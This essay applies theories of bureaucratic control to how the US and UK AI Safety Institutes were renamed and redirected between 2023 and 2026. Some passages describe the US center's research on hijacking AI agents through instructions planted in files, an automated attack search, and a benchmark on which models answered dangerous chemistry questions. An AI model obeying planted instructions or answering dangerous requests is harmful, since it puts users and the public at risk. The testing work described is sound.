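# Why agency missions change under new political leaders: theories of bureaucratic control and the redirection of government AI safety bodies

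## What an agency mission is and how it can change

A government agency carries out a public task for elected leaders, such as inspecting mines, insuring bank deposits or keeping the official time. Its mission is the purpose of that work. Agencies tend to outlive the governments that set them up, so most eventually answer to leaders whose goals differ from the founders'. Political scientists and sociologists have studied what happens then since the 1940s. Some of their theories emphasize the tools new leaders can use to change an agency, such as appointing managers, cutting budgets and changing reporting lines. Others emphasize what resists change, such as the habits of the staff or outside groups that will defend the agency.

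Two young agencies provide a useful test of these theories. In November 2023 the British and American governments each announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described both as technical bodies without regulatory powers, so neither could force a company to hand over a model or keep one off the market. The American body had $10 million and around a dozen staff, while the British one had around £100 million and dozens of researchers. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body (the UK institute) the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its own (the US center) the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the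 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The US center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement laboratory.

### Principals, appointees and career staff

A political principal is an elected or appointed leader with authority over an agency: a president, a minister, the head of a department, or a legislature acting as a body. The term comes from the economics of contracts, where a principal engages an agent to act for them. Most agencies have several principals, who may disagree. The US center answers to the director of NIST, the Secretary of Commerce and the President, while Congress controls its money. NIST (2025) attributed the change at the center to the Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the President, writing in its announcements for June 2025 that Lutnick had announced plans to "reform" the institute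 "under the direction of President Trump".

Political leaders choose some of an agency's senior staff, and these appointees usually leave when the leader who picked them does. Career staff enter through open competition and keep their posts when the government changes, and civil service rules make it hard to dismiss them for their politics. An American president can place several thousand appointees across the executive branch, while a British minister brings a handful of special advisers and otherwise works through permanent officials. In both systems, a new leader can replace the top of an agency much faster than the career staff who know how to do the work.

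### Formal and operative mission

An agency's formal mission is the purpose given in its statute, order or official statements. Its operative mission is the purpose its people, money and output actually serve. Scholars of organizations have long made this distinction. Kerr (1975), writing about reward systems that encourage the wrong behaviour, quoted a description of official goals as "purposely vague and general" and contrasted them with operative goals. His example of an official goal was the statement that all Americans are entitled to health care. Hardly anyone objects to that statement, but agreement falls once someone specifies where the money will come from and which other goals will have to wait.

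OpenStax's *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements*, a chapter of a management textbook, describes official goals as usually ambiguous and aimed at winning acceptance from an organization's constituencies, the outside groups whose support it needs. A broad formal mission also lets a new principal change what an agency does without rewriting the mission. For example, NIST's mission is to promote US innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology, according to the standard wording that MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, attached to an announcement of joint work. That mission was broad enough to cover an institute for AI safety in 2023 and a center for standards and innovation in 2025, though the center perhaps fits it better.

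A formal mission is harder to rewrite when a legislature has put it into a statute, because only the legislature can take it out. The US center had no statute of its own when Lutnick renamed it, and a House committee did not advance a bill to give it one until June 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Drift, redirection, relabeling and goal displacement

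Most cases of mission change can be classified by whether the agency's work changed and whether someone with authority intended it to. Three of the four examples below come from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to develop a poor river basin in the American South. Scholars have used the TVA as an example for most of a century.

Redirection is a deliberate change of mission that a political principal imposes. During the First World War, the US government began building a dam and nitrate plants at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, to make explosives. After more than a decade of argument about the site, Congress gave it to the new Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) for flood control, navigation, fertilizer and electricity. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the TVA's early years, traces its development from the munitions plant to the largest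 electric utility in the country. Governments can also redirect existing bodies toward safety work. In 2024, Singapore designated its Digital Trust Centre, a research body it had funded in 2022, as its AI safety institute, though Araujo and colleagues found too little information to tell whether the centre had really become one.

Mission drift is a gradual change in operative mission that no one with authority decided on. The TVA's founding act put navigation and flood control first and treated electricity as something to produce where those purposes allowed. But demand for power outgrew what the dams could supply, so through the 1950s the TVA built one coal-fired plant after another. Nobody voted to turn a regional development agency into a coal-burning power company. By the 1970s, American Heritage reported, farmers, ratepayers and owners of strip-mined land across its territory were in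 open revolt against it. Congress approved money for some of those plants, so the change could strictly be called a series of small redirections. Drift in real agencies often looks like this, because someone approves each step even when no one has approved the overall change.

Relabeling is a change of name or stated purpose that leaves the work largely as it was. Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. Researchers normally reserve that phrase for hypothetical machines that surpass people in every domain, but the order uses it for existing technology. In the passage printed in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the new term covers whatever the statutory definition of "artificial intelligence" already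 covered. NIST's general page on its AI work dates from 2017 but is now titled *Super intelligence*, and NIST last edited it the day after the signing. The change may go beyond the label, since the order also directs the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition and to consider whether it should be wider than the old one.

Goal displacement happens when an organization adopts a method to reach its goal, comes to depend on the method, and then protects it at the goal's expense. The classic account is *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Local interests were suspicious of the TVA at first, and its leaders promised to work through the valley's existing institutions, a policy they described as democracy at the grass roots. The farm programme therefore worked through the state agricultural colleges and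 their extension agents, whose closest ties were to better-off farmers. The colleges' allies gained influence over the TVA's own agricultural staff. Selznick called this cooptation, meaning that an organization admits outsiders to its decisions in order to ward off a threat from them. To keep the partnership, the TVA later sided with its partners against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor tenants and conserve soil, and gave up its policy of keeping a protective strip of public land around its reservoirs.

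In a talk for the book's fiftieth anniversary, reprinted as *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2015), Selznick still warned against separating organizational means from moral ends, and against cooptation that compromises too many of an organization's goals. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* gives him some statistical support. It used five years of performance data from 500 organizations and found that individual outside partners can shift an organization's work toward its more advantaged clients. Unlike drift, which only describes a pattern, goal displacement includes a cause. That cause is relevant to both AI bodies, which need the cooperation of much larger companies to get access to the models they test.

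### Five indicators

Within weeks of the US center's renaming in June 2025, observers disagreed about whether its mission had been redirected or only relabeled. A few days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft press release, which used a name the department later dropped and gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. After the announcement, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). In a July opinion article, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and toward innovation, speed and global competitiveness. Both views rested on little more than the announcement and the name. Five indicators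 give a firmer answer, though they take longer to collect.

The mandate text is the easiest part of a mission to check, by comparing the old and new versions to see which tasks were removed, added or only reworded. The current task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* nearly repeats what ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* printed in 2025 on foreign regulation, standards and work with other agencies, with "SI" in place of "AI". Judging by the text, the latest change of name looks like relabeling. But the text is limited evidence, because a principal can rewrite it quickly and the staff can carry on as before.

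The budget is harder to change, which makes it better evidence, but totals can mislead. The US center had $10 million for 2024/25 and still gets $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Any amount of that money could have moved from one kind of testing to another without changing the total. The split between projects would show whether it did, but governments seldom publish it for units this small.

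Who left and who arrived is better evidence of a change in mission than the head count. Specialists cannot easily switch subjects, so an office that loses its biologists and hires trade lawyers has changed, regardless of what its web page lists. Turnover in the top posts is especially useful evidence because politicization, the practice of filling or controlling posts so that staff share the principal's aims, usually appears there first.

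An agency's output is the tests, reports and guidance it produces, and their subjects matter as much as their number. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the US center had stopped publishing its research. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited public comment on a draft from the center about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. The two are more consistent than they seem, because the missing reports that Congress had asked about in August covered how particular AI systems performed, and a draft on method does not replace those.

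The last indicator, who receives the findings, is the hardest to observe from outside. The same engineers can run the same test but serve a different purpose if someone else reads the result. Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026) that the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and that its new agreements with developers allowed testing in classified settings. Only a small group of officials receives classified findings. In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

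### An invented agency

The indicators of an agency's mission may not agree. Suppose a transport ministry has a Bridge Safety Office with 40 engineers. A new minister renames it the Office for Resilient Freight, and a year later an outsider collects evidence about its mission.

| Indicator | Before | A year after | Suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate text | Protect the public from unsafe bridges | Support safe and competitive freight routes | Redirection |
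| Budget | 8 million, nearly all for inspections | The same | Relabeling |
| Staff | 40 engineers under a career director | 37 of the same engineers under a former freight executive | Unclear |
| Output | 120 inspections | 118 inspections by the same method | Relabeling |
| Who receives the findings | Anyone: the office publishes a rating for each bridge | The minister and the freight companies | Redirection |

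An engineer in this office could report in good faith that nothing has changed, but a driver who wants to look up a bridge would disagree. Adding up the rows gives a tie, so an outsider has to ask how inspections used to make bridges safer. If the ministry read each report and sent a repair crew, the mission is the same under the new name. If repairs happened because public ratings embarrassed local councils into paying for them, the minister has ended the mission, even though the inspections continue.

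The UK AI institute and the US AI center have no regulatory powers, so they can't act on their own findings as a regulator can, and their effect comes through the people who read them. A change in readership therefore matters more for these two bodies than it would for most agencies.

In the invented case, a minister might instead keep the old name and mandate but move 30 of the 40 engineers to inspecting ports. This would redirect the agency without relabeling it, and someone who followed only names and mandates would miss the change. The text of a mandate can change on the first day, budgets in the next financial year, and output later still, so a judgment made in the first month rests almost entirely on words.

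### Speed, direction and survival

A theory of why agency missions change has to explain, among other things, how quickly the two AI bodies changed. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 renamed the UK institute seven months later. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his Commerce Secretary renamed the US center less than five months later. Political scientists have documented many cases in which agencies resisted determined leaders for years.

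A mission can also change direction. Both governments shifted the emphasis from safety toward security, and the American one added competitiveness. NIST's current list of tasks for the center includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. By 2024, as Araujo and colleagues recorded, critics of the early institutes had complained that such a narrow focus could neglect national competitiveness and innovation, as well as fairness and bias. The new leaders took up only the first complaint. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that the British and American changes had independent causes, but that both moved away from testing for catastrophic risks before release as the main public theme. If they are right, a single theory may not explain both countries.

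The US center's survival remains a puzzle. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the center, with a dozen or so staff and no statute, would have been easy to close. He kept it, and by June 2026 a Republican congressman, Jay Obernolte, was steering the bill to make it permanent. It is less clear how much of the center has survived. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. Under that plan, the center would keep its name and budget line.

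## What changed at the US AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2026

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarizes the order's aims as promoting American innovation and leadership in AI, protecting privacy, reducing algorithmic discrimination and helping with disruption to jobs. Two days later the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, which would do much of the technical work that Biden had assigned to the Secretary of Commerce and NIST. The order did not mention an institute, so when Trump revoked it on inauguration day, 20 January 2025, he cancelled most of the institute's instructions but did not close the office. Lutnick renamed it on 3 June 2025.

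### Three mandates compared

Two documents define the institute's founding mandate. In its announcement of 1 November 2023, the Commerce Department asked the institute to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. The institute would also give researchers places to test for new risks and work with similar bodies in allied countries, including Britain. The institute's strategic vision, published in May 2024, set out a mission to advance the science and practice of AI safety across risks to national security, public safety and individual rights.

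Biden himself narrowed the institute's emphasis before he left office. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, he made it the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. He asked it to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, or act maliciously on their own.

In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", and he listed six tasks. The table compares these tasks with the founding documents and the page NIST was using in late 2026.

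| Subject | Founding documents, 2023 and 2024 | Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | NIST page, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | Standards for safety, security and testing | Guidelines on security, and help for industry with voluntary standards | As in 2025 |
| Testing developers' models | Tests for risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Voluntary agreements, and unclassified tests for risks to national security | As in 2025 |
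| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Absent | Absent |
| Foreign models | Absent | Assess their capabilities, their adoption, and any backdoors or foreign influence | As in 2025 |
| Other governments | Work with allied safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology | As in 2025 |
| International standards | No claim to dominance | Ensure US dominance | As in 2025 |

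Lutnick removed public safety and individual rights as reasons for testing, along with content authentication and cooperation with allied institutes. The word "safety" appears in his statement only as part of the institute's old name. He also told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum had included all three, as well as malicious action by a model on its own, which Lutnick left out. Because he wrote "such as", the center may still test for it, but staff would have to argue that the risk was demonstrable.

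Cooperation with allies continued even though the text no longer mentioned it. In a slide presentation of 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the UK institute among the center's partners. The network of national safety institutes that the US government first convened in San Francisco in 2024 also kept meeting, but its name no longer includes "safety". In its list of the center's news, NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

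The center kept its voluntary agreements, guidelines, work with other agencies and role as industry's contact point. The three new tasks were evaluating foreign models, resisting foreign regulation and securing American dominance of standards. The statement also promised regular collaboration with BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. The new tasks are about competition between countries, with the center helping the government measure who is ahead, and none is about making American models safer.

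Apart from the switch from "AI" to "SI", the late-2026 page differs from Lutnick's list only where NIST replaced both references to its Information Technology Laboratory, which runs its own AI programme, with "NIST staff". The edit might reflect an internal rearrangement, but it takes no task away from the center.

### Output before and after

The institute spent much of 2024 hiring, so the "before" column below covers about a year of published work. The "after" column covers about a year and a half.

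| Type of output | Before the renaming of June 2025 | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Two published joint tests with the UK institute, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI | More than 40 evaluations in total by May 2026 |
| Guidelines | Two drafts on managing the risk of misuse | Documents on automated evaluation, statistical methods, monitoring after release, and uplift |
| Assessments of Chinese models | None | Reports on several DeepSeek models, on DeepSeek V4 Pro and on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 |
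| AI agents | Experiments on hijacking, January 2025 | Research on cheating, a public consultation and a standards initiative |
| Work with outside evaluators | Partnership with Scale AI, announced February 2025 | First benchmark from that partnership, October 2026 |

An AI agent carries out a series of actions for its user, such as reading email and filing documents. An attacker can hijack one by hiding instructions in something it will read. The center's staff built a copy of an office software suite, used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, and measured how often planted instructions took over the agent. They also released an improved version of the test code for other researchers.

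That line of work continued after the renaming. The staff built an automated system that searches for attacks by repeatedly varying the successful ones, and that measures how much effort it takes to break a given model. The institute had developed the method to find weaknesses in agents, but by March 2026 NIST was also using it to produce evidence in a national competition. Its slides from that month used the system's results to show how much more vulnerable Chinese models were than American ones.

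The center's work on agents, which had focused on attacks, has since expanded to include adoption. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, describes three parts: industry-led agent standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. The initiative's reasoning is commercial, in that fewer firms will buy agents if customers don't trust them or if the agents can't work with one another. NIST's request for comments on agent security received around 400 submissions.

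The clearest addition to the center's work is the evaluation of Chinese models. In July 2025, the White House recommended in America's AI Action Plan that the government evaluate these models for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and censorship. The center adopted what NIST calls "rapid-fire" evaluation, in which staff test a major Chinese model soon after its release. All the individual models that NIST lists as assessed by the center since its renaming are Chinese. The center also tested American models but published far less about them.

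The institute's work with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, continued through every change of name. The institute announced the partnership in February 2025, after Trump's return and before Lutnick's statement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the resulting benchmark of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve a harmless purpose or a dangerous one. This benchmark would also have fit the institute's 2023 mandate. Scale tested about 30 models on it. They were right about half the time on average, and the best was right about 67% of the time. Even when a model recognized that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered.

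### Testing models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to pre-release testing in 2024, two years before the Trump administration took it up, and the center continued testing under those agreements after it was renamed. The administration then took two separate actions, one of which benefited the center much more than the other.

On 5 May 2026, the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says it had renegotiated its existing partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan. Companies often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses. NIST's stated purposes for the agreements included voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding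 in government of "the state of international AI competition". The details later disappeared from the center's website, according to Reuters reporting cited in TechRadar's *New Trump executive order requests AI companies 'voluntarily' allow the White House*.

The second step was an executive order, prompted largely by one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to the model, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. OpenAI announced its own cyber-capable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* credits the two releases with reshaping the administration's approach, after months of reported argument between officials worried about cyberattacks and officials opposed to safety reviews. Mythos explains the order better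 than it explains the May agreements, because the Action Plan had called for national-security evaluations nine months before anyone outside Anthropic used the model.

The drafts of Trump's AI executive order show the argument inside the administration. An early draft would have made testing mandatory, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later one would have given the government 90 days of access to each model. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Trump said he did not want to slow innovation. He signed the order on 2 June, with the access period cut to 30 days.

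The third section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, decides using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, some of whom the developer and the government choose together. Trump ruled out reading the section as creating a compulsory license.

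This section of the order doesn't mention the center. Trump assigned the design of the benchmark and the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, is among the officials they must consult. The order's wording doesn't support some press accounts that gave NIST a larger role, such as a Tom's Hardware report that described it as building the benchmark alongside the security agencies. The benchmark is also classified and covers only cyber abilities, while the center's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, and it also tests for biological and chemical dangers.

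The center's role in the finished framework is hard to establish. The agencies completed the framework by 1 August, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it was expected to mirror evaluations already under way, which would suit the center. In October a Reuters item on CNA said the center played a role in the framework but did not specify what it was. The White House had still not published the framework in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted that neither the government nor the companies had to release results or confirm that a review had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did confirm that his company had submitted its Astra model, and spoke of working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere".

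Outside critics have called for NIST to have a larger role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside can catch a mistake because the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the models independently and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. The center's own pre-release tests depend on agreements with five companies, as they depended on two agreements in 2024.

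### Continuity or new priorities

On the day of Lutnick's announcement, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the center's primary role as "more or less the same", with evaluations, voluntary agreements, guidance on security and coordination between agencies all carried over. The record since then mostly supports that judgment. The center tests more American models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers than it did in 2024, and it still convenes the task force of federal experts on AI and national security that the institute set up under Biden. In TechRadar's coverage of the June order, Sabeen Malik of the security company Rapid7 said that two administrations with very different philosophies were converging on the same concern about advanced AI.

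The five focus areas that NIST gave the center in March 2026 suggest that its priorities changed. They are spreading AI through the US economy, shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. The work on secure deployment resembles the institute's work in 2024, but the other four areas concern the success of American technology more than its effects on the public.

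The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because each describes a different part of the center's work. The center continued to test American models under a new name and with a narrower justification, which is relabeling. A political principal deliberately added the assessments of Chinese models, the work on adoption and the opposition to foreign regulation, and at least the first two have produced real work, so these tasks count as redirection.

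The redirection can be overstated. The institute's published tests under Biden already focused on biology, cyberattacks and software development, so deleting individual rights from the mandate removed a promise more than a testing programme. Timing may also partly explain the lack of earlier reports on Chinese models. DeepSeek released R1, the model that alarmed Washington, on the day of Trump's inauguration, and a Democratic administration would probably have wanted it tested too.

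The work on adoption is harder to explain as a continuation of what the institute did before. In early 2026 the center and the White House science office invited people from health care, education and finance to online meetings about what kept them from using AI. The center planned to choose evaluation projects that would lower those barriers. In 2024 the institute tested models to find out what might go wrong with them, but the new projects were partly meant to give customers the confidence to buy.

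## Control of agencies as a principal–agent problem

Lutnick changed the US center's mandate by issuing a statement, without a vote in Congress. To explain when a leader can do this and when it takes years, political scientists use the economic theory of principals and agents. The agent's work benefits the principal but takes effort, and the principal can't fully enforce the agent's promise to do it well. A homeowner who hires a roofer has this problem because she can't easily inspect the roof. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast 1989) treats the coalition of legislators and president that enacted a policy as the principal, and the bureau responsible for carrying it out as the agent.

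### The premises

In principal–agent theory, legislators delegate decisions to agencies because they lack the time and training to make them all. For example, they leave it to specialists to work out how to measure whether a language model helps a novice grow a virus. The sociologist Max Weber thought that bureaucracies protect their position by keeping what they know secret, and some later scholars concluded that a legislature that delegates has in effect abdicated. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) argue in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* that legislators usually keep the power to reward and punish an agency, so they abdicate only when they know too little to tell its helpful decisions from its harmful ones.

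This is possible because the agent has information that the principal lacks. *Designing Agencies*, a survey of the research (Gersen 2011), describes an agency as knowing more than its principal about the facts of a problem, the means of solving it, and how hard its own staff are working. At the US center, the staff who test a model know how close it came to a dangerous result and whether they had time to look harder, while the Commerce Secretary knows only what they put in the report.

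The theory also assumes that the agent's aims differ from the principal's, since hidden information would do no harm if they wanted exactly the same things. Gersen reports mixed evidence for economists' first guess, that officials try to enlarge their budgets, and notes that some agencies have turned down power. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) argued before the Supreme Court that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, and for many years the Food and Drug Administration said the same about tobacco. Scholars still don't know what a typical official tries to maximize, but the theory only requires the official's aims to differ somewhat from the principal's.

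The remaining premise is that monitoring is difficult. Lupia and McCubbins describe three ways for a legislator to learn what an agency is doing. She can watch it directly, which uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save. She can ask the agency's officials, who may not want to tell her. Or she can listen to an informed outsider, who may have reasons to mislead her.

These premises imply that principals will give more freedom to agents who share their aims, which political scientists call the ally principle. A president who takes over an office that his predecessor created has no reason to assume that it shares his aims. He can restrict what it does or change who runs it.

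### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1984 McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to monitor agencies. In a "police patrol", legislators and their staff look for problems themselves. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on the article list reading documents, commissioning scientific studies and holding hearings as examples. In a "fire alarm", Congress makes rules that let citizens and interest groups watch an agency, and waits for them to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that patrols were scarce because busy legislators sensibly prefer alarms, not because Congress neglected its duty, as critics had thought. For example, a company that dislikes a new rule will pay its own lawyers to read it and will complain to its senator.

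Some complaints are false. Lupia and McCubbins reason that a person needs both an opportunity and a motive to lie. Anyone who reports to Congress has the opportunity, so legislators can trust a complaint when they know the person making it has nothing to gain from deceiving them. Lupia and McCubbins reviewed congressional practice and concluded that Congress creates the conditions for learning often enough to manage the authority it delegates.

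Later research suggests that Congress is more active than scholars assumed in the debate of the 1980s. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that it oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than previously thought. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that this oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although he considers Congress badly designed to provide it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that even with good rules, individual legislators still need to intervene, because someone has to respond to complaints about an agency.

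Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints from outsiders, suits regulators better than it suits the US center. Companies complain when a regulator imposes costs on them, but the center regulates nobody, and some of its findings are classified. The outsiders who know most about its tests are the AI developers, who have little reason to object if the tests become easier. Congress did ask about missing reports on particular AI systems in August 2026, but that was 14 months after the redirection.

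### Control through procedure

Patrols and alarms mostly work after an agency has acted. In a 1987 article, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that politicians also control agencies in advance, through the procedures they impose. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast*, a set of student notes, quotes their hypothesis that much of administrative law exists to help elected politicians keep control of policymaking. Constituents and courts then take on part of the enforcement.

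The 1989 article explains why waiting to punish an agency is risky. Once an agency has changed a policy, some members of the coalition that passed the original law may prefer the new version and refuse to vote for the old one. McCubbins and colleagues illustrate this with air pollution. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1970, the courts ruled that the law also required the government to prevent significant deterioration of air quality. The 1970 coalition could not restore its original bargain because too many of those whose votes it needed now preferred the courts' version. Instead, Congress tightened the EPA's procedures in 1977 to guard against further surprises.

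Procedures affect an agency's decisions partly by determining whose information it depends on. A company that must prove its drug is safe has to produce the evidence, but an agency that must prove a chemical is dangerous has to find the evidence itself, and any gaps favor the manufacturer. Procedures also slow agencies down. In formal rulemaking, an agency must announce a proposed change, invite comments, hold a hearing with cross-examination, and publish its evidence and reasons. This gives groups that stand to lose time to alert legislators. McCubbins and colleagues expect Congress to use procedures to "stack the deck" for the groups that supported the original law, so that policy stays close to the original bargain even without close oversight.

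The evidence for deck-stacking is weaker than the theoretical argument for it. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied a reform of payments to doctors under Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The agency had to publish its proposal and take comments, which should have helped the doctors the reform was meant to favour, but it responded more to the doctors who expected to lose money. Gersen accepts that procedures affect policy but doubts that they do so predictably enough to give Congress control. He also sees a tension between deck-stacking and fire alarms. If procedures give a group the policy it wants, the group has no reason to sound the alarm, even when legislators would object.

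Lutnick faced almost no procedural obstacles to redirecting the US center. The center's guidance is voluntary. Gersen notes that the law on federal rulemaking exempts rules about an agency's own organization from public comment. Giving an office inside NIST a new name and task list would probably fall under this exemption.

### Bureaucratic drift and coalitional drift

All these controls guard against bureaucratic drift, in which the agent moves away from what its principals wanted. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of rulemaking deadlines, notes that fear of this drift can discourage legislators from delegating at all. Around 1990, Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle drew attention to a different danger, coalitional drift. The agent may stay loyal while its principals change, and the winners of the next election may use their authority to move the agency away from the original bargain. Gersen calls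 this legislative drift and traces the idea to Shepsle (1992) and Horn (1995), among others. Unlike mission drift, which nobody decides on, coalitional drift usually happens through redirection, because the new leaders know what they are changing.

Protecting an agency against drift by its own staff tends to expose it to redirection by new political leaders, and vice versa. An agency that promptly obeys its political leaders will not drift far on its own, but it will obey the next leaders just as promptly. Fixed terms for managers and funding from outside the annual budget can help an agency resist new leaders, but they also make it harder for its founders to correct it.

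The US center's change in 2025 was coalitional drift. The institute was doing the testing Biden had asked for when voters replaced its principal. Lutnick's complaint that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation could be read as a charge of bureaucratic drift. But the institute had no power to regulate anyone, and Lutnick wrote it a new mandate, whereas a leader trying to correct drift would have held it to the old one.

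The label does not fit exactly, because Shepsle and Horn were thinking of legislators who pass a law and later lose control of how an agency carries it out. Congress had passed no law creating the institute, so Trump and Lutnick had no legislative bargain to get around. They now risk bureaucratic drift themselves, since they inherited specialists whom the previous administration had hired for a different purpose.

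### A model on one line

A simple model shows why the redirection needed no legislation. An agency's policy is a point on a line from 0, where it works purely on competitiveness, to 1, where it works purely on safety. The House, the Senate and each president have an ideal point on this line and prefer policies closer to it. Their ideal points, which are invented, are 0.4 for the House, 0.6 for the Senate, 0.7 for the old president and 0.2 for the new one. By assumption, the agency does what the president tells it, and a new law needs the consent of the House, the Senate and the president. McCubbins and colleagues use the same three players, but on a plane instead of a line, and they also ignore veto overrides.

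Under the old president, the agency's policy is at 0.7. If no statute limits the agency, the new president moves the policy to 0.2 with an order. Both chambers would now vote for a bill that raised it to 0.4. But 0.2 is the president's ideal point, so he vetoes any bill that would change the policy, and it stays at 0.2.

Suppose instead that an earlier Congress had confined the agency to the range from 0.5 to 0.7, perhaps by requiring it to spend most of its budget on testing for dangers to the public. The old president could still have kept it at 0.7. The new president wants 0.2 but can move the agency only to 0.5, the lowest point the law allows. The House would join him in loosening the law a little. The Senate, at 0.6, would refuse, because anything below 0.5 would take the agency further from the Senate's preferred point.

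All three of the original players would have gained from this statute. The old president would have kept his policy while in office, and afterwards the agency would have been 0.2 from his ideal point instead of 0.5. The Senate's distance after the election would have been 0.1 instead of 0.4, and the House's 0.1 instead of 0.2. In the model, one possible reason no statute passed in time is that nobody knew who would win. If the House had expected a new president at 0.4, it would have preferred no statute, since that president would have given it exactly what it wanted. The model also leaves out the effort it takes to pass any law, which is a lot to put into an office with a dozen staff.

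The model also assumes that a veto does the president no harm. McCubbins and colleagues note that Congress often controls agencies through riders, which are conditions attached to large spending bills. Suppose that vetoing such a bill would hurt the president as much as moving the agency by 0.25. He would then accept a rider that moved it as far as 0.45, and the two chambers would settle somewhere between 0.4 and 0.45. Riders can therefore protect an agency that lacks a statute, but only if legislators will fight for it every year.

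The model also leaves out changes in Congress. Republicans took control of the Senate in the same month that Trump returned to office, which made a reversal less likely. The bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 could make the center permanent, but Trump would have to sign it, so it would have to allow the mission he has chosen. It might therefore preserve the center without restoring its 2023 mission.

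### Insulation by design

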